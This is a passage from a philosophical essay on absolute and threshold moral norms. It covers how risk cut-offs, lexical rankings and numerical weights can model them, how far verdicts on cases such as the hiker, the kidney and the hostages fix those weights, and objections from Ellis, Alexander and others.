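- He can bomb a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10% chance that they are all innocent and a 90% chance that they are all combatants.
- He can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile.

The expected number of innocent deaths is about 0.1 for the shooting, 50 for the bomb and a million for the missile. Yet the limit forbids only the shooting, because neither the bomb nor the missile exposes anyone to a risk above 10%.

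The missile case is a counterexample to the rule as it stands, but a small change deals with it. An absolutist could ask how likely each victim is to be innocent, and ignore how likely that person was to become a victim. Everyone in the ten cities is innocent, so the missile is forbidden however Joe picks its target. The risks of separate convictions also no longer add up, because each conviction is judged only on the evidence against that defendant. The revised rule is also closer to Anscombe's norm, which was about people whom the judge *knows* to be innocent. But it still forbids the shooting and allows the bomb, even though the bomb might kill 500 innocent people, so it needs to take account of the number of possible victims.

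The doctrine of double effect does not avoid the problem, even though people usually know what they intend when they don't know what will happen. A judge who convicts a defendant intends to punish him but may be uncertain whether he is innocent. A defender of the doctrine could say that she breaches the norm only if she intends to punish an innocent person *as such*. Huemer objects that a pilot who bombed a city to terrify its people could then plead that it would have suited him just as well if they had all been combatants. To block that plea, the norm has to cover intentional harm to anyone whom the agent has good reason to think innocent, which again requires a cut-off for how good the reason must be.

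Barrington accepts that absolutists need a cut-off and asks what it should apply to. He first rejects the simple policy of ignoring small chances. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore any possibility with a chance below 0.3%. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 civilians in it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, containing 99 and 101 civilians, with a 0.2% chance for each. The policy allows Doris to fire, because both possibilities fall below 0.3%, but doesn't allow Boris to. Yet splitting the risk between two such similar buildings clearly makes no moral difference.

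He also rejects a proposal by Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach to put a ceiling on the value of good consequences, because it works for one absolute norm but not for a ranked list of them. Suppose saving lives ranks below not killing, so its value has a ceiling of 5 million units. Saving the first life is worth a million units, and a dollar is worth one. If Gary is already going to save 5 million people by turning up to work, saving one more adds less than one unit, so under the proposal he should prefer gaining a dollar to saving another life.

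Barrington's own theory, *filtered maximization*, gives each breach a finite negative value and multiplies it by the probability of the breach. The model discards any option whose expected score is below a fixed limit, however much good the option would do. It then picks the remaining option with the highest expected value overall, still counting any risk of a breach against it. In his example killing someone scores −10 million and the limit is −1,000, so Gary may not take more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a person. His well-maintained car has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing someone, so it scores −10 and passes. Another car is no more likely to crash, but a crash would launch the world's nuclear weapons and kill 8 billion people, so it scores −80 billion and fails. (Barrington's figure is −8 billion, because he switches to a chance of 1 in 10 million.) If Gary could take an even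 safer self-driving car at no extra cost, he should, because its lower risk gives it a higher expected value at the second stage.

This is a clear improvement on infinite weights, and it puts Joe's three options in the intuitive order, with the shooting least bad and the missile worst. But it doesn't remove Huemer's paradox, because two independent acts that score −900 each will pass separately but fail together, with a score of −1,800.

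Barrington himself points out a further problem. You are aiming a gun at a woman called Amber, and 99 of its 100 chambers are loaded. If the gun would fire no bullet, many other people will die unless you pull the trigger. The model absolutely forbids pulling it, because you would almost certainly kill her. But you could toss 14 coins and pull the trigger only if they all landed heads. That plan has about a 6-in-100,000 chance of killing Amber, which is within the limit, so the model permits it if enough other lives are at stake. Barrington admits that this is difficult to justify. An absolutist could answer that if the coins all landed heads, you would again face a 99% chance of killing her, and the filter would forbid you to pull the trigger, but this answer fails if a machine tosses the coins and fires the gun.

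None of this shows that absolute norms are incoherent, but a builder who uses them still has to choose numbers. The limit on risk is one of those numbers, and Barrington's −1,000 is only an illustration. The best candidates for absolute status are norms for which the limit rarely matters, such as Anscombe's norm against convicting a defendant the judge knows is innocent. A judge can normally obey it by declining to convict. She is never quite certain, so "knows" needs a cut-off, but an ordinary heavy weight can deal with defendants whose innocence is in doubt. "Keep your promises" is a much worse candidate, because people can break a promise by doing nothing and, as Huemer observes, almost anything they do might break one they have forgotten.

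### Imitating a strict ranking with weights

Ordinary addition can often reproduce a lexical ranking if the weights are unequal enough. Score each option from 0 to 1 on every norm, where 1 means full compliance, and choose a small number ε. For three norms, from highest to lowest, the weights are

1 − ε − ε², ε, ε².

A longer list continues with ε³, ε⁴ and so on, and the top norm gets the remainder, so the weights add up to 1.

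With ε = 0.05, the weights are 0.9475, 0.05 and 0.0025. Suppose one option is better by 0.1 on the top norm, and its rival is better by a full point on both of the others. The first option gains 0.09475 from the top norm and its rival gains 0.0525 from the other two combined, so the first option wins. A difference of 0.1 on the second norm adds 0.005, twice the most that the third norm can add.

The method works only if options that differ on a norm differ by at least some minimum amount, which here was 0.1. If the minimum is δ, any ε below δ/(1 + 2δ) is small enough, however long the list; for δ = 0.1, that limit is about 0.083. If differences can be arbitrarily small, no ε is small enough. For example, with ε = 0.05, an advantage of 0.01 on the top norm is worth less than 0.01, so a full point on the second norm, worth 0.05, outweighs it.

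Simple breaches meet the condition, because a person either tells a lie or doesn't, but probabilities don't, because one route to work may be safer than another by one chance in a billion. In that case, imitating an absolute norm with weights is arguably better than having one, since it lets Gary leave the house, but the top norm is then no longer absolute. The scores also need a ceiling. If the score for saving lives could grow with every life saved, a large enough rescue would outweigh the top norm, however heavily that norm was weighted.

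Researchers who build artificial agents have tried to combine ranks with weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, proposed ranking norms and using weights only among norms of the same rank, but the simulated vacuum-cleaning robot they tested used weights alone: 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for keeping people from injury. The robot vacuumed up broken glass and damaged itself, a penalty of 200, because leaving the glass for even one step carried a 12.5% chance of injuring someone and so a penalty of at least 5,001. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, a set of 98 simulated dilemmas about runaway trolleys, turn ranks into weights. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. To get each higher weight, they add up all the weights below it, add 1, and divide by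 the smallest difference that they want to count. If that difference is 0.01, a norm against pushing people to their deaths gets a weight of 200 and a lower-ranked norm to minimise deaths gets a weight of 1. The lower norm can still outweigh the higher one when the difference on the higher norm is smaller than 0.01. For example, a plan with an extra 0.1% chance of pushing someone loses 0.2, but is still preferred if it spares two more people out of five, which gains 0.4. Every norm must also have its own rank, so Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't represent tragic dilemmas between norms of equal force.

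## How far do verdicts on cases fix the weights?

Someone building a model who gives a norm a weight of 5 or 40,000 usually justifies that number by the fact that it yields the right verdicts. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, calls this method reverse engineering: we identify which acts are permissible, then work backwards to what the weights must be. He regards it as a normal part of scientific method, and scientists do infer many quantities they can't observe from ones they can. But the verdicts usually fit a great many different sets of weights, so "must be" is too strong.

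### Three verdicts and two sets of weights

Let *K* be the weight against taking someone's kidney by force, *L* the weight of saving a life, *P* the weight against destroying the contents of a cabin, and *c* the weight of avoiding a mild chill. The weighing procedure compares totals, so each verdict amounts to an inequality between weights. Most people would accept these three:

- Nobody may take a stranger's kidney by force to save one life, so *K* > *L*.
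- The hiker may destroy the cabin's contents to save her life, so *L* > *P*.
- She may not destroy them to avoid a mild chill, so *P* > *c*.

(Strictly, "may" gives only *L* ≥ *P*, because the procedure also permits an act when the totals tie. But hardly anyone thinks that a life and a roomful of furniture weigh exactly the same.)

Together, the verdicts give *K* > *L* > *P* > *c*. The weights 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 satisfy this, and so do 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose that the storm lasts so long that the hiker can survive only by burning the contents of five cabins, each with a different owner. Suppose also that the person who needs the kidney is a surgeon, and that one of her patients will die if she does.

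| Case | Comparison | Weights 100, 10, 1, 0.1 | Weights 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a kidney to save one life | *L* against *K* | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Destroy one owner's property to save a life | *L* against *P* | Required | Required |
| Destroy one owner's property to avoid a chill | *c* against *P* | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Destroy five owners' property to save a life | *L* against 5*P* | Required (10 > 5) | Forbidden (3 < 10) |
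| Take a kidney to save two lives | 2*L* against *K* | Forbidden (20 < 100) | Required (6 > 4) |

The two models agree on all the cases we used to build them but disagree on both new ones. The three verdicts fixed only the order of the weights, and the new cases depend on their ratios.

Only the ratios could matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves every verdict unchanged. Adding the same number to every weight can change a verdict. If we add 10 to each weight in the first model, we get 110, 20, 11 and 10.1, which are still in the right order. But five owners' property now weighs 55 against 20 for a life, so the hiker must freeze. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, makes the general point that adding up values makes sense only on a scale with a fixed zero, on which we can meaningfully call one thing twice as good as another. Our three verdicts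 did not require such a scale.

### Narrowing the range

Suppose we judge that the hiker may burn the contents of all five cabins. Then *L* > 5*P*. This rules out the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, where *L* is only one and a half times *P*, but not 4, 3, 0.5 and 0.1, where *L* is six times *P*. Before the new verdict, *L* could be any multiple of *P* above 1, and now it can be any multiple above 5.

If we also thought that it would be wrong for her to burn the contents of 500 cabins, that verdict would set an upper limit, and *L* would be between 5 and 500 times *P*. We could then ask about 50 cabins, and either answer would remove a large part of the remaining range. With enough answers, we could get as close to the true ratio as we liked.

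This requires a definite intuition each time, and intuitions get weaker as the cases get closer to the tipping point. Someone who is sure about five cabins may have no idea about 50. Easy cases add very little. Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, imagines having to steal a boat to row out to a drowning person. If the boat matters about as much as the furniture, a verdict that he may take it would only confirm that *L* > *P*, as would a hundred more like it. John Broome, quoted in Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, thinks that a reason's weight "need not be anything so precise as a number". Whether or not the weights themselves are precise, a range summarizes these intuitions more accurately than a number.

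No verdict about cabins narrows the ratio of *K* to *L*, so we have to ask how many lives would justify taking the kidney. With weights of 100 and 10, ten lives produce a tie and eleven make it obligatory to take the kidney. With weights of 4 and 3, two lives are enough, which most people would reject. Rejecting it gives *K* > 2*L*, but an upper limit is harder to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that killing one innocent person would be wrong if it saved two people, but presumably permissible if it saved a billion. If taking a kidney is less bad than killing, a billion lives would justify that too. So *K* is between 2 and a billion times *L*, and two models can both fit these verdicts even if their values for *K* differ by a factor of nearly 500 million.

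Kagan observes that a prohibition on killing could in principle give way to save as few as five lives, but he expects anyone who wants to capture our intuitive beliefs to set the threshold extremely high. He adds that the numbers could instead come from a theory of what makes moral norms correct, for example that rational bargainers would agree to them. Ideally, such a theory would determine how the norms trade off against each other, so the model's builder would not have to rely on intuitions about 50 cabins. But Kagan says philosophers almost never work out such theories in that much detail.

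### An absolute norm or a very heavy one?

Suppose someone judges that taking a kidney by force is wrong in every case she has considered, including one with a thousand lives at stake. No finite number of such verdicts could show that the norm against it is absolute.

If a model with an absolute norm against taking a kidney gives the right verdict in every case on a finite list, so does the same model with a heavy enough pro tanto norm instead, provided each case has at least one option that doesn't involve taking a kidney. To find a sufficient weight, we leave the norm aside and work out, for each case, how far the best option that takes a kidney is ahead of the best option that doesn't. If *D* is the largest of these leads, or 0 if there are none, a weight of *D* + 1 is enough. An option that takes a kidney is ahead of the best option that doesn't by at most *D* on everything else and loses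 at least *D* + 1 for the kidney, so it's still forbidden. The other options keep their scores, so the choice among them stays the same.

If a life has a weight of 10 and the largest case involves 1,000 lives, then *D* is 10,000 and a weight of 10,001 is enough. The two models give different verdicts on a case with 1,001 lives, where the weighted model requires taking the kidney. But if she judges that taking it is wrong here too, the builder can add the case to the list and raise the weight again.

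The proof assumes that every case offers a way to respect the norm. When every option breaches it, as with the dictator's two lists of innocent people, a heavy weight favours the shorter list, as does lexical priority. An intuition that the judge should choose that list would therefore count against a filter but not against lexical priority. Adding risky acts does not help to distinguish a heavy weight from lexical priority. The ε-weights of the previous section failed to imitate a strict ranking only when the differences between options could be arbitrarily small, and a finite list of cases always has a smallest difference.

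A single verdict that someone may take a kidney to save a billion people would refute the absolute norm, but no list of verdicts forbidding it in particular cases could establish the norm. An absolutist can appeal instead to a general conviction, such as that no amount of entertainment could justify sentencing an innocent man. That is a judgement about infinitely many cases at once, so the proof doesn't apply to it. But it is a different kind of evidence from an intuition about a case, and someone who holds it may be extrapolating from smaller amounts without having considered the enormous ones it covers.

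### Do the weights add up?

We concluded that *L* > 5*P* because we assumed that five owners' losses count five times as much as one owner's. Tucker describes a case in which benefits don't add up this way. Helping either Bert or Ernie has a weight of 10 when he is the only person you can help, but helping both has a weight of only 18. If losses of property work similarly, and five losses together weigh only as much as four would separately, the same verdict about the hiker shows only that *L* > 4*P*. A verdict about several owners is therefore evidence about the ratio only if we assume a rule for combining their losses. If the model gets the verdict wrong, either the ratio or the rule could be wrong.

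Philosophers also rely on addition when they move from one case to another. Brown describes the best-known example, from James Rachels. In one story, a man sets out to drown his innocent cousin and does so. In another, a man with the same aim finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad, though only the first kills. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself, and so can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

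Kagan (1988) objected to arguments of this form in *The additive fallacy*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Rachels's inference assumes that if a factor matters, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan thinks this rests on the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of each factor's separate effect. If killing always added the same amount of wrongness, one pair of cases that were equally wrong would show that the amount was zero. But if its effect depends on the other factors, the fact that killing makes no difference in the drowning cousins case doesn't show that it makes none in euthanasia.

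Suppose the cabin's owner lured the hiker up the mountain and locked her out, hoping she would freeze. It may then make no moral difference whether she burns his chairs or driftwood that belongs to nobody, but we wouldn't infer from this that ownership never matters.

Some patterns of verdicts don't fit any set of fixed weights. Keeling discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which heat and rain are each reasons not to go for a run, but heat is less unpleasant when it rains. Suppose you should stay in if it is hot and dry or cool and wet, but should run if it is hot and wet. In an additive model, if heat and rain each outweigh your reasons to run, then together they must also outweigh those reasons, so no choice of weights can give the verdict that you should run on a hot, wet day.

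Keeling doesn't consider this sort of example fatal, because a defender of addition can reply that it lists the wrong reasons. On this reply, the reason against the run is discomfort, and a hot, wet day is less uncomfortable. He thinks a worse problem arises with acts that need two reasons to justify them and acts that either of two reasons would justify. In the version of the model he examines, the absence of a reason for an act counts against it as much as the reason's presence counts in favour. He argues that this version can represent either kind of act but never both, and that no plausible modification escapes the problem. The problem seems less serious when there is always a reason against the act. If destroying the furniture has a weight of 5 against it and an absent reason counts for nothing, two reasons of weight 3 justify it only together, while two reasons of weight 6 each justify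 it alone.

A model can capture intuitions like these if it gives up simple addition, but it then needs many more parameters. With simple addition, ten norms need ten weights. If any two norms can affect each other, the model needs another 45 parameters, one for each pair. If every combination can have its own total, it needs 1,023 in all. At that point, the model can match any set of verdicts about those combinations, which is a bad sign in a model meant to explain them.

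Brown thinks that the dispute about addition is less important than it looks, because a non-additive evaluation nearly always has an additive counterpart that agrees with it about complete situations. He uses Kant's view that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. To put invented numbers on it, let the four combinations have these values:

- virtuous and happy: 10
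- virtuous and unhappy: 2
- vicious and unhappy: 0
- vicious and happy: −6

Happiness adds 8 in a virtuous person and subtracts 6 in a vicious one, so it has no fixed value. Brown solves this by dividing the situation into different parts, assigning 2 to being virtuous or happy, 8 to being virtuous or unhappy, 0 to being vicious or happy, and −8 to being vicious or unhappy. Exactly three of these descriptions are true of any person, and their values always add up to the right total. For someone virtuous and happy, the total is 2 + 8 + 0 = 10.

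This is ingenious, but it takes four settings to reproduce four values, and in Brown's construction the number of basic parts always equals the number of complete situations. The additive counterpart can therefore match Kant's view of these four combinations without helping us predict his view of a fifth. Addition was attractive in the cabin example because we could use a few weights in many cases, and Brown's version doesn't let us do that.

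### Weights that change with the case

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whom Tucker quotes, objected to comparing moral weighing to a kitchen scale, because a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is on the scale. *Atomism* is the view that a reason likewise has the same weight in every case. Dancy prefers *holism*, the view that a consideration can be a strong reason in one case, a weak one in another and no reason at all in a third. For example, a promise is normally a reason to do what you promised, but perhaps not if somebody forced you to make it.

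Tucker accepts holism and thinks it is compatible with adding weights on a scale. He distinguishes the *default weight* that a consideration has in itself from the *embedded weight* that it has in a particular case. When the two differ, something in the case has to explain why. This may be an undercutter (Tucker's word is *disabler*), an amplifier or an attenuator, as in the example of the cake, or an *enabler*, which gives weight to something that has none by default. We add the weights only after making these adjustments. On this approach, Bert's and Ernie's benefits can still be added. Each could have a weight of 10 alone but 9 alongside the other, for a total of 18.

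Tucker thinks the best argument for holism comes from our partiality towards people close to us. In his example, he can save his wife or two strangers but not all three, and it seems permissible for him to save his wife. If each life has an impartial weight of 10, two explanations fit this verdict equally well. The marriage could be an additional reason to save her, with a weight of at least 10, or it could amplify the reason he already has, at least doubling its weight.

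Another case might separate the two explanations. Suppose he can relieve either his wife's headache, with a weight of 0.1, or a stranger's much worse pain, with a weight of 5. If the marriage adds 10 whenever he can help her, relieving her headache has a weight of 10.1 and comes first. If the marriage doubles the weight of helping her, the headache rises only to 0.2 and he should help the stranger, which seems right. But someone who prefers the first explanation can reply that the marriage gives him a large reason to save her life and a much smaller one to relieve her headache, which also fits but requires another weight.

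An amplifier or attenuator adds at least one number to the model, for its strength, and the builder also has to choose a rule for applying it. A disabler needs no number for strength, since it removes the whole weight, but the builder still has to decide what it disables and when. Verdicts help little in choosing the rule. In the simulations by Alcaraz and colleagues, models fitted with the wrong one of their four rules still predicted between 93% and 96% of new verdicts, about as many as when the rules matched. A model can therefore be good enough for prediction and still give the wrong account of how the considerations interact.

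Dalia Drai argued that a holist who uses a scale has no principled way to assign default weights. Tucker replies that we can reverse-engineer them from verdicts like any other weights. He is right that this is possible in principle. But suppose a builder sets *P* at 1 and *L* at 10, and then finds that people say the hiker may not burn five owners' property. An atomist who adds weights would have to change them, but a holist can keep them and suggest that losses to several owners amplify one another. The verdicts then constrain the default weights only if we can check the amplification independently, for example by seeing whether it also explains our verdicts about damaging five cars.

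### Justifying and requiring

The two weights that left the hiker free to break in or stay outside also explain why more ordinary acts can be optional. Your enjoyment makes it permissible to go out for dinner, but it doesn't make it wrong to stay at home. Tucker's explanation in *The Weight of Reasons* is that self-interested reasons generally have more *justifying* weight, which makes an act permissible, than *requiring* weight, which makes a permissible act required. Tucker adapts this distinction from Joshua Gert.

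We can't always explain the same freedom by saying that the two options are equally good or "on a par", a relation that Ruth Chang suggested for comparable options when neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Tucker (2022) points out in *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons* that you are permitted to buy a car even though it would be better to give the money to an effective charity. If the gift is better, the two options are neither equal nor on a par.

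A case from Frances Kamm, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows what a second weight can do. You have promised to meet a friend at a café. On the way, you see a child in a burning building. You could save the child but suffer severe burns, go on to the café, or stand and watch. Many people think that you may save the child, or keep your promise instead because the burns are too much to ask, but that you may not just stand and watch.

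The encyclopedia gives the child's life a weight of 100, the promise 25 and avoiding the burns 500, purely for illustration. If each has only one weight, you are forbidden to save the child, since 500 outweighs 100. We can instead treat those figures as justifying weights and use them as requiring weights too for the child and the promise, but give avoiding the burns a requiring weight of only 50. We then compare the options in pairs, ignoring anything that both options in a pair achieve.

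- You may save the child. The justifying weight of 100 exceeds both the 50 that requires you to avoid the burns and the 75 that requires you to avoid them and keep your promise.
- You may go to the café, because avoiding the burns and keeping your promise have a justifying weight of 525 against a requiring weight of 100 for the child.
- You may not stand and watch. You would avoid the burns at the café too, so nothing justifies breaking the promise, which has a requiring weight of 25.

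This matches all three intuitions, including the one that the rescue was heroic and not wrong. But the builder has had to give each reason a second weight and adopt the rule about ignoring shared benefits.

The verdicts also lose some of their grip. Write *J* for justifying weight and *R* for requiring weight. Our original three verdicts now give

*R*(kidney) > *J*(life) ≥ *R*(property) > *J*(chill).

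The three verdicts order only four of the eight weights. They leave out the requiring weight of a life, because none of them was about whether somebody *must* save one. To measure it we would need different cases, such as one in which a passer-by could save the hiker only by burning his own furniture. If he must do it, the requiring weight of her life exceeds the justifying weight of keeping his furniture. The hiker's own case isn't enough to determine this weight, since most of us are more confident that she may break in than that she must.

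### Can each case have its own weights?

Ross left the balance in each case to judgement, so a follower of his can reject the search for general weights. On this view, a life and a cabin's contents have weights only in a particular storm, and those weights may differ in the next one. The weights 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 are then not rival theories, because there are no general weights for them to describe. For the same reason, it is no objection that our verdicts fail to fix a ratio that holds in every case.

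This position is coherent and may well be true. Thomson's photograph and the owner who locks the hiker out both suggest that property has no single weight. But if the weights are set afresh for every case, a model can predict very little. The hiker's permission to burn the contents of one cabin, for example, would imply nothing about burning the contents of five.

Ross's follower does face one constraint, which is that cases alike in every morally relevant respect must have the same weights. Someone who says that the hiker may burn one owner's chairs but not his neighbour's has to point to a difference between the cases, such as that the neighbour's chairs are all he has left of his father. That difference must then matter in other cases too, unless something about those cases explains why it doesn't.

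## If a norm is not absolute, where should it give way?

Ross's follower settles each conflict as it comes. Many philosophers who reject absolute norms want a more general answer, at least about killing. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares two people who could each kill one innocent person to save others. Leona, a surgeon, could kill a healthy patient in for a check-up and use his organs to save five people. Janik discovers nuclear devices that will kill everyone from Washington to Boston. He can disarm them only with a detonator inside a bystander, who will die if Janik removes it.

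*Deontology* is the view that some acts are wrong because of what they are, even when they would have the best results. *Threshold deontology*, also called moderate deontology, adds that the norm against such an act gives way when enough is at stake. On this view Leona may not kill her patient, but Janik may kill the bystander. The legal philosopher Michael Moore adopted the label for himself in 1989. *Deontology at the Threshold*, by his critic Alexander (2000), explains that Moore thinks we may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but may, and perhaps must, if the number is large enough. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017) reports that Moore compares this to a dam, where rising water has no effect until it reaches the top and spills over.

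### Three rules

Thomas Nagel once suggested, as an example, that killing one innocent person might be permissible to prevent the deaths of fifty. That figure doesn't tell us how many lives would justify killing two people, or a million. For that we need a rule. Let *h* be the number of people killed and *b* the number saved. Here are three simple rules for when the killing is permissible:

- a fixed surplus: *b* − *h* ≥ *S*
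- a fixed ratio: *b* ≥ *r* × *h*
- a mixture: *b* ≥ *S* + *r* × *h*

The mixture becomes the surplus rule when *r* is 1 and the ratio rule when *S* is 0. The weighing procedure of the earlier sections is equivalent to a ratio rule. If each killing has a weight of 500 and each life saved has a weight of 10, killing is permissible when it saves at least 50 people per victim.

To compare the rules, suppose all three require 1,000 lives to justify killing one person. The surplus is then 999 and the ratio is 1,000. For the mixture, we can set *S* at 990 and *r* at 10. The table shows how many lives each rule requires.

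| Number killed | Fixed surplus | Fixed ratio | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,009 | 10,000 | 1,090 |
| 10 million | 10,000,999 | 10 billion | 100,000,990 |

The surplus rule looks reasonable for one victim but much too lax for many. It would allow someone to kill 10 million people for a net gain of 999 lives. Hardly anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save 900 would accept that.

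The ratio rule avoids this result, because it requires the same gain for each victim however many there are. But Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, argues that a ratio that seems right for small numbers can seem wrong for millions. We might feel that killing ten innocent people is justified only if it saves ten thousand, which is a ratio of 1,000 lives saved per victim. If an atomic bomb would kill 10 million innocent people and save the human race of 7 billion, it would save only 700 lives per victim, so the same ratio would forbid using it.

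Wonnell's case is easier than it needs to be, since the 10 million would presumably die anyway if nobody used the bomb. A fairer test would put them in deep shelters where they would survive unless someone used it. Even then, most people would probably find it hard to accept that humanity should die out because the ratio of lives saved to lives taken was too low.

The mixture in the table permits the bomb, but it also permits killing ten people to save 1,090, far fewer than ten thousand. For other settings to match both of Wonnell's verdicts, *S* + 10*r* must equal 10,000, so that killing ten people requires saving exactly ten thousand, and *r* must be below 700, so that the bomb is permissible. Killing one person then requires saving *S* + *r* lives, which equals 10,000 − 9*r* and so must be more than 3,700. Anyone who thinks 1,000 lives would be enough to justify killing one person has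 to reject one of Wonnell's verdicts or give up the mixture.

A builder could instead use a ratio of 1,000 for small numbers and a lower one for large numbers. That fits all three verdicts, but the builder must also choose where the ratio falls and how far, and adding settings for each awkward verdict risks overfitting. Wonnell concludes instead that the two cases raise separate moral issues and that no linear rule can cover both.

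### Threshold functions in law

In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, the legal scholars Zamir and Medina (2010) apply this approach to public policy. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves a policy if its benefits exceed its costs. Zamir and Medina propose adding moral constraints to the analysis, such as one against harming people. If a policy infringes a constraint, a mathematical threshold function determines whether its benefits are great enough to make it permissible. They apply the method to counter-terrorism, free speech, discrimination, contracts and paternalism.

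The advantage is that officials have to state their assumptions. If a government wants to detain innocent people to prevent an attack, it has to say how much harm it expects to prevent and how much would be enough to justify the detention. But Wonnell worries about abuse, because the method leaves officials "many degrees of freedom". They choose the threshold and often which act the constraint applies to. Suppose a newspaper is about to publish something that would ruin a man's reputation. One official might say that the constraint forbids the government from silencing the newspaper, and another that it forbids the newspaper from harming the man. Each can then demand a very large benefit before allowing the act she already opposed.

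Anyone building such a model also has to decide which benefits count. Samantha Brennan, whose account Cook discusses, proposes two limits in addition to a required total benefit. First, a person's benefit counts only if that person has at least some minimum at stake, so preventing minor headaches could not help justify a murder, however many there were. Second, at least one of the people who benefit must have as much at stake as the victim.

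Cook shows that these limits can produce strange results. Suppose a million people will lose their thumbs unless someone removes one innocent person's arm. Brennan's theory forbids removing the arm because nobody else would lose as much as the victim. But if one more person is about to lose an arm, the thumbs can all count. Cook would count every benefit, including the headaches, while denying that a million headaches could justify murder. But unless he caps the total weight of headaches, some larger number of them would justify it.

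### Why that number?

Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, asks where the threshold comes from. Terrorists demand that you murder an innocent person. In Act 1, the murder would save one hostage, in Act 2 it would save two, and so on up to Act 400, where it would save everyone on a hijacked plane. Suppose that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right. The threshold deontologist then seems to be committed to four claims that can't all be true:

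1. There is a number at which the murder becomes right.
2. Any choice of number is arbitrary.
3. The number marks the boundary between right and wrong.
4. The boundary between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

Suppose that the murder becomes right at Act 27. The fact that 27 deaths are much worse than two doesn't explain why 27 are enough and 26 are not. There might be a reason we haven't discovered, but Ellis finds it hard to imagine what we could learn about 27 deaths that would provide one. He is also unconvinced that a wise person would judge where the line falls. Judgement needs a basis, and without one he thinks the appeal to wisdom is "little more than bluff and rhetoric". Ross left the balance between duties to perception, so he would have to answer this objection too.

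Ellis thinks the problem arises because the two sides are *incommensurable*, meaning they have no common measure. He contrasts murder with speeding. If you speed on an empty road to get someone with a heart attack to hospital, nobody can say exactly what speed would be too fast. But speed limits exist to prevent death and injury, and you are breaking one to prevent a death, so we know what sort of considerations matter. For a deontologist, the wrongness of murder doesn't depend on any such aim, so nothing seems to connect it to a particular number of deaths.

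This argument is strong, but it probably proves less than Ellis wants. Our confidence in comparing murder with deaths in extreme cases is some evidence that the two can be compared, since that confidence would be odd if they had no common measure at all. Ellis grants the verdicts on Act 1 and Act 400 only for the sake of argument, but he also says that the middle ground between absolutism and maximising good results may seem more certain than either theory. Still, confidence about the extremes doesn't settle the wide range of cases between them or explain why the threshold lies at any particular point.

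According to Moore's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Alexander also objects that thresholds are alien additions to the theory, made only to escape devastating counterexamples. This objection differs from Ellis's, because a theorist might have a good reason to think there must be a threshold somewhere but no reason to put it at 27.

### Strange cases at the threshold

Alexander also argues that thresholds give strange results. Cook quotes three of his cases, which all assume that torturing one innocent person is permissible only if at least 100 lives are at stake.

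In one case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture his innocent mother until he tells them where one hostage is. Only 99 people are now in danger, which is below the threshold, so the police have to stop. They have tortured her to save one person, which the threshold should have ruled out.

Cook replies that the police should continue, because the torture is a single process and the rescue of all 100 hostages justifies it from beginning to end. He accepts that if the terrorist stopped talking after revealing where fifty hostages were, the torture would never have been permissible. The police can't know in advance whether that will happen, so they also need to know how likely a full rescue has to be to justify starting. Cook's reply also implies that when one hostage is left, the police must go on torturing the mother to save him.

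A ratio rule could avoid the problem if it measured torture by its length. If saving each hostage takes a hundredth of the full ordeal, the ratio stays the same throughout. But the rule would then also permit the police to torture someone briefly to save a single hostage, which most threshold deontologists would presumably reject.

In another case, there are only 99 hostages. A man in a wheelchair is near enough to the bomb to risk injury but not death. The police trick him into moving closer, so that 100 lives are at stake, then torture the terrorist's mother and save everyone. The man may be better off, since he has escaped a risk of injury. Cook argues that the police act wrongly in luring him, because they use him as a means to the torture, and 100 lives are just enough to justify the torture alone, not the luring as well. This seems right, but Cook also accepts that the police may torture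 the mother once the man is near the bomb, which means that she loses her protection because the police wronged someone else.

Finally, the police might torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister to save 100 people, since they don't know whether torturing one would be enough. If it would have been, only one of the tortures was permissible. Alexander asks whose right the police violated. Cook answers that the wrong was impersonal. The police broke the norm against torture one more time than was permissible, but they didn't violate either sibling's right. This avoids the question, but it can't explain why the police owe the brother and sister an apology and compensation. The hiker who breaks into the cabin owes something to its owner because the loss is his, and the siblings surely have at least as strong a claim.

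### Does it help if the threshold is vague?

Many defenders of thresholds deny that a norm gives way at an exact number. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. In the same way, Act 1 could be clearly wrong and Act 400 clearly right even if no act in the series is the last wrong one.

Ellis accepts for the sake of argument that wrongness can come in degrees. We can even imagine cases between Act 56 and Act 57, such as murdering someone to save 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel. But he points out that even a vague threshold has to be somewhere, and "roughly between 50 and 60" needs a justification as much as "56" does. We know roughly where red becomes orange because speakers agree about which things are red and which orange. Ellis thinks agreement can't similarly settle where murder becomes right, because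 a person has to be able to judge that her whole society is wrong.

He is right that vagueness gives us no reason to prefer one range to another. Vagueness does answer the complaint that a threshold must be exact to exist, but it helps less with Alexander's hostages. Even if the threshold is only roughly 100, one remaining hostage is clearly too few to reach it.

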